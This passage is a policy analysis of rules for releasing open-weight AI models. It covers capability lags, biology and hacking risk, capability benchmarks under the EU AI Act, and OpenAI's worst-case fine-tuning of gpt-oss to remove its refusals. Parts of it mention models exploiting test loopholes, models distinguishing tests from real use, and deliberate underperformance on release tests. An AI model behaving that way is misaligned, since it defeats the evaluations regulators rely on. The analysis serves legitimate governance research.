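Each model's score falls inside the interval of the model before it. A reviewer who compared only neighbouring releases might have concluded every time that the new model added nothing measurable. Yet over 11 months the scores rose by 9.4 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the first and last intervals don't overlap. (The index measures general capability, and a test for one specific danger might have shown larger or smaller steps.)

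A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at the models available on a particular date. The comparison would then become a limit on absolute capability, which the regulator would need some way to measure. Or the regulator could cap the total increase allowed in a year, so that open models kept improving, but slowly enough for defences to keep up.

Both remedies are limited because a regulator controls only some of the world's developers. Chinese companies published all five models in the table. If a foreign developer has already released a model that helps with a certain attack, blocking an equally capable domestic one does little to prevent that attack. Judging releases by added risk takes this into account, but it effectively lets the least cautious developer anywhere set the standard for everyone else.

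### Biology

The main objection to any relative rule is that some attacks require only a certain level of ability, and once an open model provides it, a stronger closed model doesn't take it away. Toner divides AI policies into those that target the frontier and those that target a fixed capability, and she puts policies on AI help with biological weapons and with hacking critical infrastructure in the second group. She accepts that frontier models can help defend against weaker ones in some cases, but sees this as one part of adaptation and not a substitute for the rest.

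Biology fits her description well. A novice trying to make a known pathogen needs a model good enough to guide the work, whether or not a better one exists elsewhere. Defenders may also gain little from their lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxin someone designed with a weaker one. Many useful defences, such as DNA screening, protective equipment and vaccine factories, depend on laws and construction at least as much as on AI.

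How close models are to that level is less certain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems with experiments. Those results are for AI models in general, not open ones, and good advice doesn't guarantee that a novice could carry out the work. Toner quotes OpenAI's statement in a safety document that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. She took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

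AISI says that its estimate of the lag for hacking can't be applied to other capabilities, so the length of the delay in biology is unknown. If it is close to the four months of the general index, it is far shorter than the years it can take to build vaccine capacity. A cutoff that rises with the frontier would keep that delay from growing, so absolute capability is the better basis for a rule on this kind of harm.

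Specialised models would fall below a rising cutoff as easily as a fixed one. AlphaFold, a protein-structure model from Google DeepMind, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. They warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

### Cybersecurity

The gap matters more in cybersecurity, because software makers can send a fix to millions of machines in days. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

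However, finding a flaw first protects people only once they have installed the fix, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders had already found these flaws, so a better model would have helped them only by getting the update out faster.

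Some organisations take much longer than a browser maker to respond. In The Next Web's article, the critic Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. AISI's four to seven months may be enough for a large software company with access to the best closed models. It is probably too little for hospitals and power companies that run old equipment, and for them the absolute capability of open models matters more.

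Open models can also be much cheaper to run, which the capability gap doesn't reflect. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far than the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Pilz and colleagues note that large companies can respond by running many more copies of their own models, but someone would have to pay for that defence at every organisation that needed it. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

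A regulator might conclude that the cutoff can rise for hacking but has to stay fixed, or even fall, for biology. A compute cutoff can't be set separately for the two, because a developer publishes one set of weights containing everything the model has learned. If the regulator raises the cutoff because software companies are keeping up with new attacks, it also allows the release of models that are more helpful with biology, unless developers can keep that knowledge out of them.

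## Can the cutoff be set by measured capability?

A regulator can set the cutoff by measured capability. More efficient training would not loosen this cutoff, because it limits what a model can do, regardless of what its developer spent on training. But capability is hard to measure, because scores depend on how the tester runs the model, and people can keep improving published weights long after the test.

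### What a regulator could measure

One option is a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Training a model for one familiar test raises its composite score only a little, and the scale stays usable when harder tests replace old ones. But the index is imprecise as a legal trigger. The updated DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2, with an interval from 139.2 to 148.2. With a legal limit of 145, R1's central score would be below the limit but the top of its interval would be above it, so the law would also have to state how sure the regulator must be.

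A limit could instead be based on how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks a model can complete, which is the measure METR uses. Legislators can picture a day's work more easily than 145 points on an index. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete had lengthened in a year from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. The law would also need to specify a success rate, because the task length METR measured for Kimi K2 was almost four times as long at 50% success as at 80%.

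Both of these measure general capability, but a regulator could also test for specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on severe risks, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. A limit like this is tied directly to the harm it is meant to prevent, and it doesn't restrict harmless models. But evaluators can't watch novices make weapons, so they ask the model questions about laboratory work instead, and they can only test for dangers they have thought of.

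### General models and dangerous models

Generality is the range of tasks a model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a general-purpose model can be far from the frontier. A model can also be dangerous without being general.

ESM3, a biology model that works with proteins, illustrates the difference between measuring generality and measuring danger. The EU's AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, which requires "significant generality". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that the Act never defines the phrase, so it is unclear whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. Yet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models puts biological and chemical weapons among the central risks that developers must assess. A biology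 model that helped with such weapons would exceed a limit on dangerous capabilities but could still fall below one on generality.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the reverse case. It writes software, answers science questions and solves competition mathematics, so a strict limit on generality would keep it closed. But OpenAI judged it to be below the High capability threshold in both biology and hacking, even after deliberately training it to be dangerous.

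The efficiency argument predicts that the open tier will become more general, and only a limit on generality would stop that. With a limit on danger alone, open models could become as general as developers can make them, provided they kept passing the tests for weapons and hacking. That would satisfy someone who objects only to those harms, but someone who also worries about unforeseen harms has a reason to want a limit on generality as well.

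### Defining generality for the EU

In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act's terms. The studies don't represent the Commission's position.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from psychologists' theories of human intelligence. Out of 14 cognitive abilities, they choose four that they think a general-purpose model needs: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Their procedure has three steps:

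1. Label each test question with how much it demands of each ability, on a scale that starts at zero. A language model can do the labelling from written instructions, and a set of more than 16,000 labelled questions already exists.
2. For each ability, set aside the questions that demand more of some other ability. The model's score is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. Average the scores, or count how many of them reach a minimum.

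They would like each level to correspond to the share of people who can solve its questions, such as one in 1,000 for level 3 and one in 100,000 for level 5. Confirming level 5 directly would mean testing about 100,000 people, so the top of the scale would have to be extrapolated.

The table gives average scores for some of the models compared. The distilled models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek retrained on R1's output.

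| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 2.35 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 3.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 3.90 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | undisclosed | 5.33 |

The 7-billion-parameter model performs nearly as well as one 58 times its size. The 14-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o, and it would fall below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold even if Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens and the regulator added R1's training compute. A capability limit would catch models like these, while a limit on size or compute would not. However, the four abilities don't include recalling obscure facts, which small models do worst at, so the averages probably overstate their capability.

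Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers, but think 4.0 matches what people would intuitively call general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o. But by their averages, GPT-4o falls just short of 4.0 and the 14-billion-parameter model exceeds it. At 4.5, only o1 would qualify. They find that the threshold level affects the result much more than the averaging formula does.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the six studies, deals with the Act's higher category, the most advanced models. It combines benchmarks, using a statistical method to find the weights that best capture how models differ overall. Its example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (weight 3.27), MMLU-Pro (2.60), MATH Level 5 (2.30) and HumanEval, a programming test (1.98). To score a model, the regulator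 writes each result as a fraction of 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

The regulator picks a reference model, and that model's score becomes the threshold. If the reference model is GPT-4o, the threshold is 0.99. A model that scores 70%, 50%, 50% and 85% on the four tests gets 1.04 and is over the limit. If it scored 48% instead of 50% on GPQA Diamond, it would get 0.97 and be under. That difference is about four of the test's 198 questions, which could easily be luck.

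To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and then any that scores below, for example, 40% on GPQA Diamond or 45% on MATH Level 5. Even Gemma 3 27B, which runs on a gaming graphics card, exceeds the thresholds for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

Measures like these could help the Commission decide whether to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. According to the Joint Research Centre's editors, the six studies cover capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks and reach (the number of users) as grounds for classification under Article 51 and Annex XIII of the Act. Capability is the most useful of these for a decision about releasing weights. Safety benchmarks often measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and users can train refusals away. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic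 risk* describes the study on reach, which proposes that the EU's AI Office add up usage figures that companies already collect. Those figures exist only after release, and they don't count people who run a downloaded copy on their own machines.

### Why the scores are hard to rely on

Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. When they published, they suspected that HumanEval had saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close. They therefore recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. Zhang and colleagues later put the best attainable score on MATH Level 5 at 94% for models with only 13 billion parameters. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks for a capability measure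 as an option alongside compute, but warns that turnover in benchmarks leaves companies without legal certainty.

Saturation is a smaller problem for a fixed release limit than for the EU's approach. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models, so it needs tests that can still tell them apart. A regulator who wants to keep models above GPT-4o's level closed only needs tests that separate models near that level, and those tests keep working after stronger models answer every question. Leaked questions would still distort the results, but they make a model look stronger than it is, so a developer who hopes to release a model openly has a reason to keep them out of the training data.

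Copying the six-monthly review for open release would cause a different problem, because the release limit would rise with the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues would raise the threshold as the best models improve because the Act refers to the most advanced models of the day. To keep a release limit at a fixed absolute capability, a regulator would have to replace outdated tests without changing the level they represent.

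A model's measured capability depends on how it is tested. Gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers trained away the refusals and improved its knowledge of biology, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. Burden and colleagues note that a model with web search can find information it doesn't hold, so a regulator also has to specify which tools the model gets during testing.

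Hobbhahn and colleagues would fix the test conditions in detail. They would have models reason step by step without worked examples, run most tests three times, and give agents a command line, Python and a text editor. This makes scores comparable, which is enough to rank models, and the researchers say they don't need the best possible performance. But a release test should measure something close to a model's best performance, because users will choose their own tools and let the model reason for as long as they can afford.

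A developer who wants to publish a model has a reason to underperform deliberately on the official test. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model. That deterrent is weaker for open models, because users can download one and find out how good it is. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban training on the test questions, rely on whistleblowers and statistical checks, and replace the developer's score with the regulator's if the regulator's is substantially higher.

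Dangerous capabilities could also go unnoticed before release because of how the model itself behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

A developer learns a model's capability only after paying for most of its training. If the model is over the limit for open release, a company can still sell access to it, but a university or non-profit that trained it in order to publish it may have no such fallback. Testing partly trained copies would give an earlier warning, though final training could still push the model over the limit.

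### What users can add after release

Better algorithms can still undermine a capability limit by improving models whose weights are already public. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computation for each answer. Users can apply a new technique of this kind to a model that passed its test a year earlier.

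The regulator would therefore need a margin. Pistillo and colleagues report that such methods are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute. That is about 0.3 to 0.6 points on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, or between a quarter and just over half of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A margin that wide would keep many models closed even though they were well below the limit when tested.

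Developers have so far had little success in making models resist modification. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that attackers often undo safety training within dozens of steps of further training. The best defences hold for several hundred steps when outside testers attack them, but even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection in some experiments. However, a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers.

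A release rule also has to specify when an improved copy of a model needs its own test. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) offer two methods in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. A regulator can compare the two versions' capabilities or answers directly, or use the compute and data that went into the change as a proxy. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are hard to set for either method, and that researchers still need to check how well the proxies predict changes in behaviour.

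### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If users will modify a model, the regulator should test a modified version. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a modified version before release.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran it at OpenAI on a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. Rewarding gpt-oss-120b for complying with dangerous requests cut its refusal rate to almost 0% and left its general abilities intact.

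For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes. They compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests, from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web search. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

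The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice problems from security competitions, but its score on professional-level problems rose by no more than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

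OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's model card. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study included no novices, although High is defined by what novices could do with a model's help. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins. Wallace and colleagues used a small amount of training data and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. A better-prepared attacker might therefore get more from the model.

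OpenAI also modified only its own model. DeepSeek-R1 and the other open models might have improved just as much with the same treatment, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, and it doesn't establish how dangerous those models already were. gpt-oss may also have been only slightly below the High threshold in biology, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High the month before gpt-oss came out.

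Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, without outside oversight, and that comparison with existing models sets a standard that keeps shifting. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Government institutes have since tested some open models, but their results can come too late for a release decision. AISI, for instance, published its hacking results for GLM-5.2 the month after Z.ai released the weights.

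### Compute first, then capability

Worst-case testing is too expensive to apply to every model. In a two-stage design, training compute determines which developers must submit a model for testing, and the test results determine whether they may publish it. This uses compute as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss having developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training, which would leave time to prepare the tests.

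Efficiency gains still weaken the first stage. Suppose the regulator wants to keep models as capable as GPT-4 closed, and tests only those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, then about 16 months after GPT-4 a developer could match it with less compute than that and publish the model without a test, even though the capability limit was meant to keep it closed. Erben and colleagues therefore call for regular reviews of compute thresholds.

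However, the regulator can set the first-stage threshold much lower than a release cutoff, because a harmless model above it would be tested, not banned. Lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP would give the regulator another year at the same rate of progress. More than 200 models had passed 10²³ FLOP when Pistillo and colleagues wrote. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run, so screening 200 models on one benchmark within that limit would cost at most $200,000. Giving each model a worst-case test with the $1 million budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined would cost $200 million. The regulator would therefore need cheap intermediate tests to choose the few models that justify a $1 million test.

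The regulator could also drop the compute threshold and start with the cheap tests. More efficient training would not weaken this rule, but every developer would have to run the tests and report the results honestly. A specialised biology model could also score too low on a general exam like MMLU-Pro to be tested for biological danger. Such models need a separate trigger, based on their training data or purpose.

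### Openness on conditions

*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, develops a broader version of capability-based release. It would allow open release only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed, with stricter conditions for more capable models. The evidence could be a safety case, a structured argument that a system meets defined safety standards.

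Most models could remain fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let only approved researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patient data. Other researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

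Özcan and colleagues argue for common standards by comparing two models from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Its higher scores are weak evidence that R1 was equally dangerous, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that general benchmarks don't match Anthropic's risk tests. But nobody outside DeepSeek could tell whether R1 would have passed those tests.

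The proposal leaves the thresholds for safety institutes and specialists to develop. Restricted downloads are also riskier than the comparison with medical data suggests. If one approved researcher leaked the weights, the limited release would become permanently open, so the controlled environment is safer for models that fail a test for serious danger.

### How much evidence should a restriction need?

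Advocates of open models object that tests like these are too weak to justify keeping a general-purpose technology closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default. It says governments should restrict a model only if they have strong evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk and can't reduce that risk by less burdensome means. In August 2025 the article judged that even the best models gave criminals and terrorists negligible advantages. It adds that others can block the same harms, as when security companies fix software flaws or suppliers control the ingredients of weapons.

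The article also describes the drawbacks of restricting open models. Auditors can inspect an open model for hidden faults, and businesses can run it without sending private data to its developer. Users had already published more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. If the strongest models all stayed closed, everyone else would have to rent them from a few companies.

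This objection is strongest against limits on general capability, because a score above GPT-4o's on a composite of school-style exams is no evidence that anyone will come to harm. The objection is weaker against a test in which evaluators train the model as an attacker would and find that it can do something dangerous.

The evidence has also changed since the article appeared, though not decisively. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons, although this does not show that the models provide such help. Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on such safeguards, because users can remove them. Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, since the evidence might come from a model that nobody can withdraw.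 Bengio and colleagues note that acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while delay can leave society exposed.

AI Frontiers' article accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document their decision. Özcan and colleagues also want outside scrutiny. When the result is unclear, the article would let the developer publish, while Özcan and colleagues would make the developer first show that the risks are under control. Wallace and colleagues call their results noisy, and some of their tests had margins of error several percentage points wide. For models close to a threshold, the rule for unclear results could therefore decide more releases than the threshold's exact position.
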